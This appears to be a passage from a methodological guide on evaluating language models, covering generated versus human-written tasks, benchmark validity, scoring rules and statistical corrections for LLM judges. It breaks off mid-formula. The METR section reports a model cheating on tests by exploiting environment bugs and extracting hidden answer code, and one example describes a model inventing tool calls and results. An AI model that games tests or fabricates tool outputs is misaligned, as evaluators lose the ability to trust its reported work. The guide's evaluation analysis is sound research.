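When people write the tasks, the model under test does not choose the topics, difficulty or wording. A model asked for 200 research questions may write mostly about subjects that its training data cover well, where it is likely to make the fewest mistakes. Its questions may also be tidier than real ones. The institute's researchers send vague requests, misspell names and ask about studies they only half remember, any of which could lead a model to invent something.

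The main arguments for generated tasks are cost, freshness and control. *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (Majurski and Matuszek, 2025) describes a system in which a model writes questions and answers about each part of a document, such as a textbook. Creating and running a benchmark with GPT-4.1, the most expensive model used, cost about $16 on average. People still choose the documents, so the model does not decide the subject matter. Because the model can consult the document as it writes, it can produce questions that it could not have answered from memory.

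New tasks matter because a public test can end up in the training data of later models. A generator can write tasks after the tested model's training has ended, but it may repeat old test questions from its own training data. Bean and colleagues therefore recommend checking for this when a model writes the tasks.

Control means being able to vary one property of a task at a time. *SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) presents a set of 62,899 model-written documents for testing library work, such as recognising a text's subject or genre. In real collections, subject and genre go together. Sermons are mostly about religion, so a program that only recognises the style of a sermon will seem to recognise the subject. Bommarito chose each document's subject and genre independently, which makes it possible to test the two skills separately, though it also produced some odd documents, such as sermons about biotechnology.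 If the institute's requests on obscure topics were also its longest ones, it could vary topic and length independently to find out whether obscurity or length leads to invented citations.

### Two reading tests rewritten by a model

*What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) examines what changes when models rather than people write a test. It uses two tests that people wrote about Wikipedia passages, CondaQA for reasoning about negation and DROP for reasoning about quantities.

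Both tests contain small edits that check whether a model has understood the text. In one CondaQA passage, a man loses nearly all his possessions in a fire but keeps a guitar and a car, and the question is whether he could use his guitar after the fire. In an edited version only the car survives, so the answer changes from yes to no. Each CondaQA question comes with four versions of its passage, and a model gets credit for the bundle only if it answers correctly for all four. The DROP edit used here adds a reasoning step to the question.

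Gill and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo write new questions and edits about passages from the same datasets. The instructions written for human workers gave poor results, so the team designed new prompts, had the model write eight questions per passage and kept the first that passed automatic checks. One of the researchers judged 72.8% of the final CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions valid under the original guidelines. When 16 language-technology researchers compared generated and human-written items without knowing which was which, they often preferred the generated ones. They rated 64.5% of the generated CondaQA questions valid, compared with 58.1% of the originals.

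The team then kept only valid generated items and had three people answer each question. Because people supplied the correct answers for both versions of the tests, the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of who wrote the tasks. Each cell below gives a model's score on the human-written version, then on the generated one. The DROP score for single questions gives partial credit for overlapping words.

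| Model | CondaQA, single questions | CondaQA, whole bundles | DROP, single questions | DROP, question and edit both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.7 → 79.7 | 39.5 → 45.5 | 59.3 → 81.8 | 28.0 → 56.0 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 → 84.1 | 37.2 → 47.7 | 61.7 → 84.8 | 34.0 → 60.0 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 → 83.1 | 41.9 → 52.3 | 74.3 → 90.9 | 60.0 → 76.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0 → 81.4 | 51.2 → 36.4 | 50.5 → 74.6 | 28.0 → 30.0 |
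| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.7 → 76.3 | 39.5 → 38.6 | 57.9 → 75.8 | 22.0 → 44.0 |

Every model scored higher on the generated single questions, by 0.4 to 14.3 points on CondaQA and 16.6 to 24.1 points on DROP. Gill and colleagues call Llama the one exception to the general pattern because it did much worse on the generated CondaQA bundles, but Qwen also did slightly worse on them.

GPT-4-Turbo did not benefit unusually from having written the questions. Its gain on single CondaQA questions was the second smallest, and on DROP it gained less than GPT-4o and Llama. The other two OpenAI models gained the most on CondaQA, but on DROP the OpenAI models and the two non-OpenAI models both gained about 21 points on average. The generated questions seem to have been easier for models in general. Gill and colleagues suggest that the prompts may partly explain this, since breaking the writing into small, checkable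 steps could have made the questions both valid and simple. They also note that the human authors interpreted the guidelines more freely and sometimes added flourishes.

The size of the DROP gap is less certain than its direction. The human-written sample was unusually hard. In the table, o3-mini scores 74.3 on it and Llama 50.5, but they had scored 84.3 and 70.9 on the larger set it came from. Compared with the larger set, the generated questions were easier by only 6.6 and 3.7 points. The team also dropped generated questions on which fewer than two of the three people agreed. Ambiguous questions are likely to be hard for models too, so this step alone could have raised the scores on the generated version.

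### Rankings and absolute scores

A tester who only wants to know which model is best may not mind an easier test, provided that it puts the models in the same order. Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two orders are. For *n* models without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. A value of 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

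On single DROP questions, the five models rank in the same order on the human-written and generated versions, so the rank correlation (ρ) is 1. On single CondaQA questions, GPT-4o moves from last place to first, two models drop two places, and the other two move by one, so ρ is −0.3. Gill and colleagues conclude from the CondaQA results that generated tests can't yet reliably replace human-written ones, even for comparing models.

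Majurski and Matuszek reached a more favourable result with far more material. They took 100 passages from each of 12 datasets that already had human-written questions, and had models write new questions about the same passages. Across the models they tested, the rankings on the generated and human questions had a Spearman correlation of 0.91. The accuracy scores themselves had a Pearson correlation of 0.74. (Pearson's correlation measures how closely the scores follow a straight line.)

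However, many of the human-written questions in that comparison made no sense without their passage, so a model reworded them, and it also wrote wrong options for the multiple-choice version. For example, "What day was the game played on?" became a question that named Super Bowl 50, the stadium and the city. Only one of the 12 datasets needed no such editing. This editing may have made the two sets more alike than model-written questions and unedited human-written ones would be.

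The choice of models may explain part of the difference between the two studies. The five models in the CondaQA comparison were all fairly strong, and their scores on the human-written questions were within 11 points of each other. The percentages for whole bundles are consistent with a sample of only 43 human-written and 44 generated bundles, so one bundle would change a score by more than two points. With differences this small, models can easily switch ranks by chance. Majurski and Matuszek compared models of widely differing sizes, and almost any reasonable test will rank a very large model above a very small one.

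Bommarito tested their claim on a different kind of task. He used 24 embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers that other programs can compare, and ranked them by how well they helped classify texts into 21 subjects. He then repeated the ranking with two sets of human-written texts: 3,016 passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of free books, and 4,924 catalogue records from LCSHBench, a benchmark of library subject headings.

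| Rankings compared | Spearman correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SHELF and Project Gutenberg | 0.870 | 0.61 to 0.98 |
| SHELF and LCSHBench | 0.765 | 0.43 to 0.96 |
| Project Gutenberg and LCSHBench | 0.958 | 0.86 to 0.99 |

The rankings also agreed when he replaced classification with searching, grouping texts and comparing pairs, judged by a criterion he had set in advance for those three tasks. This supports the claim for small and medium-sized embedding models on subject labels, but not for chatbots answering questions or for the other properties in SHELF, such as genre, for which he had no comparable human-written texts. Here too, the range of models mattered, as the correlation with LCSHBench fell from 0.765 to 0.655 without the three weakest.

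The scores themselves did not carry over to text written by people. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached an F1 of 0.88, averaged over the 21 subjects, when trained and tested on SHELF. The same method reached 0.51 when trained and tested on Gutenberg and 0.56 on LCSHBench. When Bommarito trained it on SHELF and tested it on Gutenberg, it scored 0.32. Generated text does not fully explain that last drop, because a classifier trained on Gutenberg scored even lower on LCSHBench, at 0.21, although people wrote both.

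SHELF remained the easiest set even with all documents cut to 200 words. One reason is that the writing models often named the subject. The name appeared in the first 200 words of 19.1% of SHELF documents, compared with 6.1% of Gutenberg passages. But deleting such words from SHELF lowered scores by only about three points, which leaves most of the gap unexplained.

A rank correlation can't reveal a gap like this, because it ignores everything except the order. Adding 20 points to every score, or halving every score, leaves ρ unchanged. Pearson's correlation is also blind to both changes, since the new scores still lie on a straight line with the old. Suppose the institute measures how often three models invent citations, once with generated requests and once with its researchers' requests (illustrative figures):

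| | Generated requests | Researchers' requests |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 5% |
| Model B | 2% | 10% |
| Model C | 4% | 20% |

Both correlations are 1, and model A is the right choice on either test. But someone who relied on the generated requests would expect only a fifth as many invented citations as readers will meet. They would also underestimate the detector's precision, which falls as errors become rarer. On model B's summaries, precision would be 27% in the generated test and 67% in the other. The institute would need results from real requests to calibrate a generated test before using it for absolute claims.

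### Whether two tests measure the same thing

A high correlation between a generated test and a human-written one is also weaker evidence than it looks that both measure the same ability, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on most others. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, draws on two ideas from psychology. Convergent validity requires scores on tests of the same ability to correlate, and discriminant validity requires them to correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on tests of something else. For example, if MATH scores predict results on a history quiz as well as they predict results on FrontierMath, there is little reason to think that either maths test measures mathematical skill in particular.

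The standard way to express this is the latent factor model:

**x** = **Lf** + **e**

Here **x** is the list of a model's test scores, **f** is the list of underlying abilities, and **e** is the list of errors specific to each test. The loadings in the matrix **L** measure how strongly each test depends on each ability. Two maths tests should both have a high loading on mathematical ability, and a history quiz should have a lower one.

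In the simplest case, a single ability underlies all the tests. If the scores are on a standard scale and the errors are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings on that ability. Tests that all have a loading of 0.85 on "being a good model" would correlate at 0.85 × 0.85, or 0.72, whatever they were designed to measure. Kearns describes a study of 591 models in which pairs of benchmarks had a similar average correlation, 0.73, and a smaller study in which the average was 0.56. Much of this correlation may arise because larger models tend to do better at nearly everything.

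Bommarito's results show why the distinction matters for generated tests. The models' ranking on SHELF's subject task correlated at 0.870 and 0.765 with their rankings on the same task with human-written texts, and at 0.815 with their ranking on SHELF's genre task. The subject ranking was therefore about as close to the ranking on a different skill as to the rankings on the same skill with human-written texts. The two SHELF tasks share their documents, which may push up the 0.815, and all three intervals are wide. Still, the agreement with human-written texts could largely reflect which models are better overall. A better test would be whether SHELF's subject ranking predicts the ranking on human-written texts more accurately than its genre ranking does.

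Many benchmark papers lack this kind of evidence. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences, and found that 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity and 35.2% compared the benchmark with others on a similar subject. These percentages are approximate, because when two reviewers read the same paper, they agreed only moderately (0.524 on a measure like kappa). The study's eight recommendations are that benchmark designers define what they want to measure, measure nothing else, sample tasks representatively, disclose reused data, prepare for contamination, compare models statistically, analyse errors, and justify the claim that the test measures what it should.

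### Weaknesses of human-written tasks

A set of tasks written by people is not necessarily representative. Among the benchmarks in the review, 12.3% drew all their tasks from data that happened to be easy to obtain, and another 27.0% drew some. Only 17.1% used any random sampling. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. The examiners choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score does not predict how it will handle larger numbers.

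If the institute keeps a log of requests, it can draw a random sample from it instead of asking a few colleagues to make some up. Rare but important requests may need a larger share of the sample. Suppose 5% of requests concern law, and that 48% of the legal summaries and 8% of the others contain an invented citation. A sample of 100 requests of each kind gives a raw rate of 28%. Weighting each rate by its share of real requests gives

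0.05 × 48% + 0.95 × 8% = 10%

which is the rate in ordinary use. The institute still gets a usable estimate for legal requests, which a simple random sample of 200 would have represented with about ten cases.

A public set of human-written tasks can lose its value when models learn the answers from training data. Rewording the tasks does not always prevent this. Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Reasoning*, looked for signs of memorised answers by making models answer maths questions immediately, without written working. In one question, six books make a stack 12 inches thick, with 80 pages to the inch, so the answer is 160 pages per book. They reworded such questions without changing the numbers, and wrote versions with new numbers that needed the same calculation. A model that has memorised the answer "160" should do worse when the numbers change.

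They tested two specialised models on MATH questions that the models' developers said had been in the training data. For comparison, they used GSM1K, a set of school maths questions that appeared after both models were trained.

| Model and questions | Original | Reworded | New numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, MATH | 49.3% | 43.1% | 31.3% |
| DeepSeek-Math, MATH | 37.3% | 30.0% | 20.4% |
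| Qwen2.5-Math, GSM1K | 23.3% | – | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM1K | 16.0% | – | 18.3% |

Changing the numbers sharply reduced accuracy on the questions the models had trained on, and hardly affected it on the others. Rewording the questions left some of the advantage from training. But evidence that a model has seen a question doesn't show how much that raises its ordinary scores. Qwen2.5-Math had also trained on GSM8K and memorized some of the answers, but it did not need them when it could write out its working. It got 95.8% of the original questions right and 96.2% of those with new numbers.

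Exposure to test questions during training can matter more on harder tasks. Lan and colleagues took two harder question sets and trained models on reworded versions of half the questions in each. Accuracy rose on those halves but not on the others. Bommarito also cites a finding that some models scored up to eight points lower on GSM1K, which was built to resemble GSM8K, than on GSM8K itself. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some tasks unpublished so that later results on the public and private tasks can be compared.

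In this case, generated tasks helped to check human-written ones. A model wrote versions of the questions with new numbers, and two other models checked them. Human raters then sampled 100 questions from each of two sets and found 99 correct in each. Most of the generated questions were about as hard as the originals.

Experts make mistakes in the tasks they write. In June 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI revised FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems, and addressed errors in 42% of them. The share with wrong answers may be lower, since some corrections may have been to unclear questions. Coding tasks have the same problem when their tests are flawed.

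Wrong reference answers account for a larger share of recorded failures as models improve. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong reference answers, and that models answer those 50 correctly but are marked wrong. A weak model that fails another 300 questions has 350 recorded failures, 14% of them due to the wrong reference answers. A strong model that fails only 30 others has 80 recorded failures, and the share rises to 63%. Comparing strong models or studying their failures then mostly reveals errors in the answer key.

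A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them. Harder tasks solve this for a while, but people need time to write them. SHELF shows that generated tests can have the same problem. On its 21-subject task, the best twelve of 25 setups score within 0.046 of one another, while the best score on its 133-genre task is only 0.26.

**Paid writers who use models.** A tester who pays people to write tasks may unknowingly receive text from a model. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues reported that many crowdworkers were using language models for a paid summarising task. That finding covers one task and the models of the time, but workers paid per item still earn more by working faster. Gill and colleagues point out that even workers who write everything themselves may reuse the same few patterns for speed. A tester who needs human-written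 tasks can pay by the hour, ask for drafts, or use requests that people wrote for their own purposes.

### How the scoring rule changes the result

Even when tasks are well chosen, the score also depends on what evaluators count as success. An evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, shows how much that choice can matter.

METR reports a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. If a model completed 90% of one-hour tasks, 50% of ten-hour tasks and 20% of thirty-hour tasks, its time horizon would be ten hours. The time horizon does not measure how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains.

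GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which for METR means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
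| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. The upper limit in the second row is more than five years of full-time work. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several long tasks, which were already scarce and are the most informative for a capable model. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more.

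To see how the results can differ so widely, suppose a model makes 20 attempts at tasks of a certain length, succeeding honestly in 4, cheating in 10 and failing in 6. Its success rate is 4 out of 20 (20%) if cheating counts as failure, 4 out of 10 (40%) if the tester excludes the attempts with cheating, and 14 out of 20 (70%) if cheating counts as success. Only the last rate is above 50%, so how the tester counts cheating determines whether these tasks are shorter or longer than the model's time horizon.

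The choice of rule can also change how models rank. The Decoder reports that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimate is below 16 hours under the standard rule and far above it under the other two.

Each way of scoring cheating supports a different claim. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model does the work as instructed, but it may underestimate what the model could do if cheating were impossible, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Excluding attempts that involve cheating gives a fair estimate of that ability only if the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest, and it may well cheat most on the tasks it finds hardest. Counting cheating as success treats an answer obtained by cheating as completed work. METR believes that the wording of tasks and prompts affects how often models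 cheat, so a task's author can influence the result even under a fixed scoring rule.

The institute faces a similar choice with summaries that have no references. Suppose 200 of its 900 clean summaries have none, although every request asked for them. If the institute counts these as clean, 100 of 1,000 summaries are faulty, or 10%. If it excludes them, the rate is 100 out of 800, or 12.5%, which is the chance that a summary with references contains an invented one. If it counts missing references as a fault too, the rate is 300 out of 1,000, or 30%. A model that learned to leave out references would improve on the first measure and get worse on the third.

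## Correcting many machine labels with a few human ones

People can label a few hundred outputs carefully, while an instrument can label tens of thousands but makes an unknown number of mistakes. Testers can have the instrument label every output and people label a random sample, then use the sample to measure the instrument's error and correct for it. This improves the estimate of the AI's overall error rate but does not correct individual labels.

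The share of outputs that a detector flags usually needs correcting, because it rarely equals the share that is faulty. The institute's detector flagged 13.5% of the 1,000 summaries when 10% were faulty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the direction of the bias depends on the true rate. For a detector with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the flagged share is too high when fewer than a third of the outputs are faulty, and too low when more are. Running the detector on more summaries makes the estimate more precise but does not reduce this bias.

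### Why the human sample has to be random

Having people check only the flagged outputs leaves the number of missed errors unknown, as with the ACL papers, even though most of the errors are in the flagged outputs. For example, if people read the institute's 135 flagged summaries and confirm errors in 90 of them, they still don't know how many of the unflagged summaries contain errors.

Using these labels to correct the detector gives absurd results. Because people read only flagged summaries, the detector appears to have flagged every summary with an error (100% sensitivity) and every clean one too (0% specificity). People found errors in 67% of these summaries, 33 percentage points below the detector's 100%. Subtracting 33 points from the overall flagged rate of 13.5% gives a negative error rate.

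In a random sample, the detector's verdict doesn't affect which summaries people read, so passed summaries appear in their usual proportion. The institute can also sample flagged and passed summaries separately, provided that it chooses at random within each group and weights the results. Suppose the detector flags 18% of 10,000 summaries, and people read 250 flagged and 250 passed ones. If 60% of the flagged and 2% of the passed summaries are faulty, the estimated rate is

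0.18 × 60% + 0.82 × 2% = 12.4%

Each passed summary in this sample represents about 33 others, so one missed error changes the estimate by a third of a percentage point.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It starts from the two ways in which a flag can arise. The detector flags some of the faulty outputs and some of the clean ones:

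flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

flagged rate − (1 − specificity) = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

and therefore

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a detector with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90 flags 20% of a batch, the estimated share of faulty outputs is (0.20 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.75, or 13.3%. The detector would flag 10% of a batch with no errors, so only the other 10 points are evidence of errors. Each percentage point of faulty outputs raises the flagged rate by 0.75 points, so those 10 points correspond to 13.3% of outputs.

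The denominator is called Youden's J. If it is 0, the detector flags clean outputs as often as faulty ones, so the flagged rate contains no information about the true rate.

### Uncertainty in the correction

The formula treats sensitivity and specificity as known, but the tester has usually estimated them from a limited number of human labels. In the example, the estimate would fall from 13.3% to 9.7% if the specificity were 0.87 instead of 0.90, and rise to 16.7% if it were 0.93. An interval calculated without this uncertainty is far too narrow.

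When the human labels and the batch are separate random samples, the approximate variance of the estimate is

(*f*(1 − *f*)/*N* + (1 − *r*)² × *b*(1 − *b*)/*m*₀ + *r*² × *a*(1 − *a*)/*m*₁) / J²

Here *f* is the flagged rate among *N* outputs, *r* the corrected rate, *b* the specificity measured on *m*₀ clean outputs, and *a* the sensitivity measured on *m*₁ faulty ones. Suppose *N* is 10,000 and people labelled 400 clean and 100 faulty outputs. Using only the formula's first term gives a 95% interval of 12.3% to 14.4%. The full formula gives 9.6% to 17.1%. Most of the added width comes from uncertainty in the specificity, because most outputs are clean.

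Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give a medical example in which one person's test result greatly changes the corrected rate. A rapid HIV test was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%. In a separate validation study, the test detected 208 of 221 infections and gave one false positive among 32 uninfected people. Correcting for these error rates gives an estimate of 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Without that false positive, the corrected rate would have been 5.7%, and with one more it would have been below zero.

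Published intervals do not always account for uncertainty in the estimates of sensitivity and specificity. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* considers four interval methods, three of which assume sensitivity and specificity are known. The fourth, Rogan and Gladen's own, relies on a normal approximation and performs poorly. Lee, Zeng and colleagues use an adjusted version that adds one success and one failure to the counts behind each estimate of sensitivity and specificity. They simulated a judge that accepted 90% of correct answers and rejected 70% of wrong ones, with 200 human labels. Their 95% interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. The interval around the uncorrected score almost never did, except at a few values of the true accuracy.

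### Prediction-powered inference

A simpler correction does not need sensitivity and specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, add the average difference between human and machine labels to the machine's average. They note that this estimator already existed in many forms, including in survey sampling. For an error rate,

estimate = machine rate on the unlabelled outputs + (human rate − machine rate on the labelled sample)

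Suppose the institute draws 500 of 10,500 summaries at random for people to label. The detector flags 18% of the other 10,000 and 17% of the 500, while people find errors in 12% of the 500. The detector overstates the error rate in the sample by 5 percentage points, so subtracting 5 points from 18% gives an estimated error rate of 13%.

The 95% interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of the differences / *n* + variance of the machine labels / *N*)

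where *n* is the number of human labels and *N* the number of other outputs. The difference on a single summary is −1 for a false alarm, +1 for a miss and 0 if the labels agree. If the detector caught 51 of the 60 faulty summaries in the sample and wrongly flagged 34 of the 440 clean ones, the interval is 10.4% to 15.6%. The 500 human labels alone would have given 12%, with an interval of 9.2% to 14.8%. After all that machine labelling, the interval is only slightly narrower.

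The reason is that this version relies too heavily on the detector. The sample contains one percentage point fewer flags than the other summaries, and the formula treats that as one point fewer errors. But only 51 of the 85 flags in the sample were right, so a smaller adjustment makes more sense. A weight *λ* provides it:

estimate = human rate + *λ* × (machine rate on the unlabelled outputs − machine rate on the labelled sample)

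A weight of 1 gives the simple version, and a weight of 0 ignores the detector. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the machine's labels are biased. Here, a weight of about 0.55 minimises the variance.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval | Human labels needed for the same precision without the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
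| Detector alone, uncorrected | 18.0% | 17.2% to 18.8% | – |
| Human labels alone | 12.0% | 9.2% to 14.8% | 500 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 13.3% | 9.9% to 16.6% | about 360 |
| Prediction-powered, weight 1 | 13.0% | 10.4% to 15.6% | about 580 |
| Prediction-powered, weight 0.55 | 12.6% | 10.4% to 14.7% | about 870 |

The uncorrected detector's estimate has the narrowest interval but is almost certainly wrong. Rogan–Gladen does worse here than ignoring the detector, because errors in the estimated sensitivity and specificity outweigh what the 10,000 machine labels add. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that, in large samples, the prediction-powered estimate has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimate.

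Lee, Zeng and colleagues derive a condition under which Rogan–Gladen is more precise than human labels alone, given unlimited machine labels. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 0.85 when half the outputs are faulty, and at least 0.93 when a tenth are. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, met the condition. GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

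### When the outputs change

Rogan–Gladen works better when the human labels come from an earlier batch. Suppose the institute reuses its 500 labels a year later, when 30% of summaries are faulty, and the detector's sensitivity and specificity have not changed. The detector now flags 30.9%. The simple prediction-powered correction still subtracts 5 points and gives 25.9%, while Rogan–Gladen gives the correct 30%. The results differ because the average difference between human and machine labels depends on how common errors are, while sensitivity and specificity need not change with it.

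They can still change for other reasons, such as a new model with a different writing style. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used two LLM judges to mark biology answers from two models. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. Dividing by such a small number greatly magnifies any error in the estimates, and the Rogan–Gladen intervals for Gemma's accuracy covered most of the range from 0 to 100%. Applying one shared correction to both models reversed their ranking. Labelling a new random sample from the current outputs avoids this problem, but gives up the saving from reusing old labels.

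Fiedler recommends that reports state whether and how the scores were corrected, the number and source of the human labels, and which sources of uncertainty the intervals include. Fiedler also recommends giving the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J, with intervals. When J is low, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than picking the correction with the most favourable result. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reports that most pipelines treat a judge's output as the truth or apply informal fixes, such as combining several prompts, without modelling the judge's error rates.

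### How many human labels a judge can save

In the table, the best correction made 500 human labels worth about 870. More machine labels would not raise that figure much. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that any unbiased method which treats the judge as a black box and uses a random human sample can multiply the value of the human labels by at most

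1 / (1 − *ρ*²)

where *ρ* is the correlation between the human labels and the judge's labels. (This is not the correlation between two judges' errors.) In the institute's sample, *ρ*² is about 0.45, so the limit is 1.8, even with millions of machine labels.

Their main theorem states that if a judge agrees with the ground truth on at least half of the cases but is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, *ρ*² is at most 0.5. Such a judge can at most halve the number of human labels a tester needs, for example from 1,000 to 500.

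The judge makes a mistake when it misses one of the model's wrong answers or raises a false alarm about a right one. Each miss counts as a mistake for both the model and the judge. So if the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model, it must raise at least as many false alarms as it catches errors, and at least half of its flags are wrong. For example, suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and a judge flags all 100 wrong answers along with 100 right ones. The judge agrees with the ground truth 90% of the time and misses no errors, but *ρ*² is only 0.44 and the limit is again 1.8.

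The theorem has several conditions:

- People mark each output right or wrong, and the judge does the same. Dorner and colleagues extend the bound to judges that give probabilities, but only for prediction-powered inference.
- People label a simple random sample. More elaborate sampling can sometimes do better.
- The judge's accuracy means its agreement with the ground truth about the model's answers, which can differ from its accuracy when it answers the questions itself. On a multiple-choice question, the judge and the model may choose different wrong options, and the judge will then correctly mark the model's answer wrong.

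Judges can save more human labels when judging is much easier than the task, or when the model under test is weak. If a judge makes only a fraction *ε* as many mistakes as the model, the bound on the saving from prediction-powered inference rises to 2/*ε*. A tenfold saving would require a judge that makes at most a fifth as many mistakes as the model. Looking up whether a paper exists in a database could meet that standard if the database has few gaps.

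In experiments with models available in 2024, Dorner and colleagues found that the possible gain from right-or-wrong verdicts stayed below a factor of two, except when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the gain was often well below that. A newer judge may save more human labels when evaluating an older model, but the limit still applies when the evaluated model is at least as good at the task as the available judges.

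A machine judge that usually agrees with human labels may not reduce the number of human labels needed. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time, and a judge approves a random 95% of its answers without reading them. The judge's labels will match the human ones in about 90.5% of cases, even though they contain no information about which answers are right.

### Estimating error rates without ground truth

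Latent-class methods are designed to work without human labels. They treat the true state of each output as unknown and infer the error rates from how often several instruments agree.

The classic design, which Hui and Walter described in 1980, applies two tests to two populations in which the disease is not equally common. The institute could run two detectors on summaries about well-known topics and on summaries about obscure ones. The six unknowns are the error rate in each group and the sensitivity and specificity of each detector. The detectors can both flag a summary, both pass it, or disagree in either direction. Within each group, the shares of these four outcomes add up to 100%, so each group supplies three independent numbers, and the two groups together supply the six that the method needs.

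This works only if each detector has the same sensitivity and specificity in both groups. That is doubtful here, because databases may have more gaps on obscure topics. The detectors' errors must also be independent, given the true state. The method can then write the share that both detectors flag as

true rate × sensitivity₁ × sensitivity₂ + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity₁) × (1 − specificity₂)

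When two detectors share mistakes, they agree more often than this formula allows for, and the method takes the extra agreement as evidence that they are accurate. Suppose both have a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and that 10% of summaries are faulty in one group and 30% in the other. With enough data, the method gives these results:

| Correlation between the detectors' errors | Estimated sensitivity | Estimated specificity | Estimated error rates |
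|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 95.0% | 10.0% and 30.0% |
| 0.4 | 94.1% | 97.1% | 11.6% and 30.3% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 13.5% and 30.5% |

At a correlation of 0.4, the method underestimates both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate by about 40%. The error cannot be detected from the data, because the wrong estimates reproduce every observed share exactly.

LLM judges often violate the independence assumption, though some pairs of judges do so less than others. On one set of response pairs, Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading judges from different companies, but only 0.07 between those judges and small open-weight ones.

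Judges who give conflicting verdicts cannot all be right, whether or not they are independent. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses this fact in an alarm that checks whether at least one possible answer key would give every judge a required accuracy. If no such key exists, at least one judge falls short, but the alarm does not show which.

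## Comparing a model with and without a safeguard

A safeguard is anything a developer or user adds to a model to prevent bad output, such as a prompt that forbids invented references, a classifier that blocks certain answers, a required check or a human review. A tester finds out whether a safeguard works by comparing outputs produced with it and without it. Statisticians call the two sets of outputs the arms of the comparison. The result is the difference between two error rates, and a detector accurate enough to estimate one rate can still get the difference wrong.

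### Changing only the safeguard

Both arms should use the same model, settings, tasks, tools and compute budget. The budget is the easiest to overlook. Suppose the institute adds a step that instructs the model to reread its summary and delete any doubtful references. This takes a second call to the model, and a second draft might be better even without the instruction about references. A fair baseline would also get a second call, with a neutral request to revise.

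The baseline should also resemble a system that someone would use. Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani (2026), in *AgentAM*, tested an assistant built on Claude Opus 4.5 that answers questions about metal 3D printing by calling prediction programs. For one baseline, they removed the programs but kept the instructions to use them. In 80% of 725 runs, the model wrote out an invented call to a program, sometimes with an invented result. With a neutral prompt, it wrote no such calls, but it still gave unsupported values, verdicts or settings in 90% of the runs that asked for predictions. The first baseline is therefore weak evidence of how the model fabricates when its instructions don't mention missing tools, as they acknowledge.

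Using the same requests in both arms, which is called pairing, prevents one arm from getting easier work. Suppose the institute runs 300 requests through each arm, and people label all the summaries:

| | Faulty with safeguard | Clean with safeguard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty without safeguard | 25 | 35 | 60 |
| Clean without safeguard | 5 | 235 | 240 |

The error rate falls from 20% to 10%. If *b* requests are faulty only without the safeguard and *c* only with it, out of *n* requests, then

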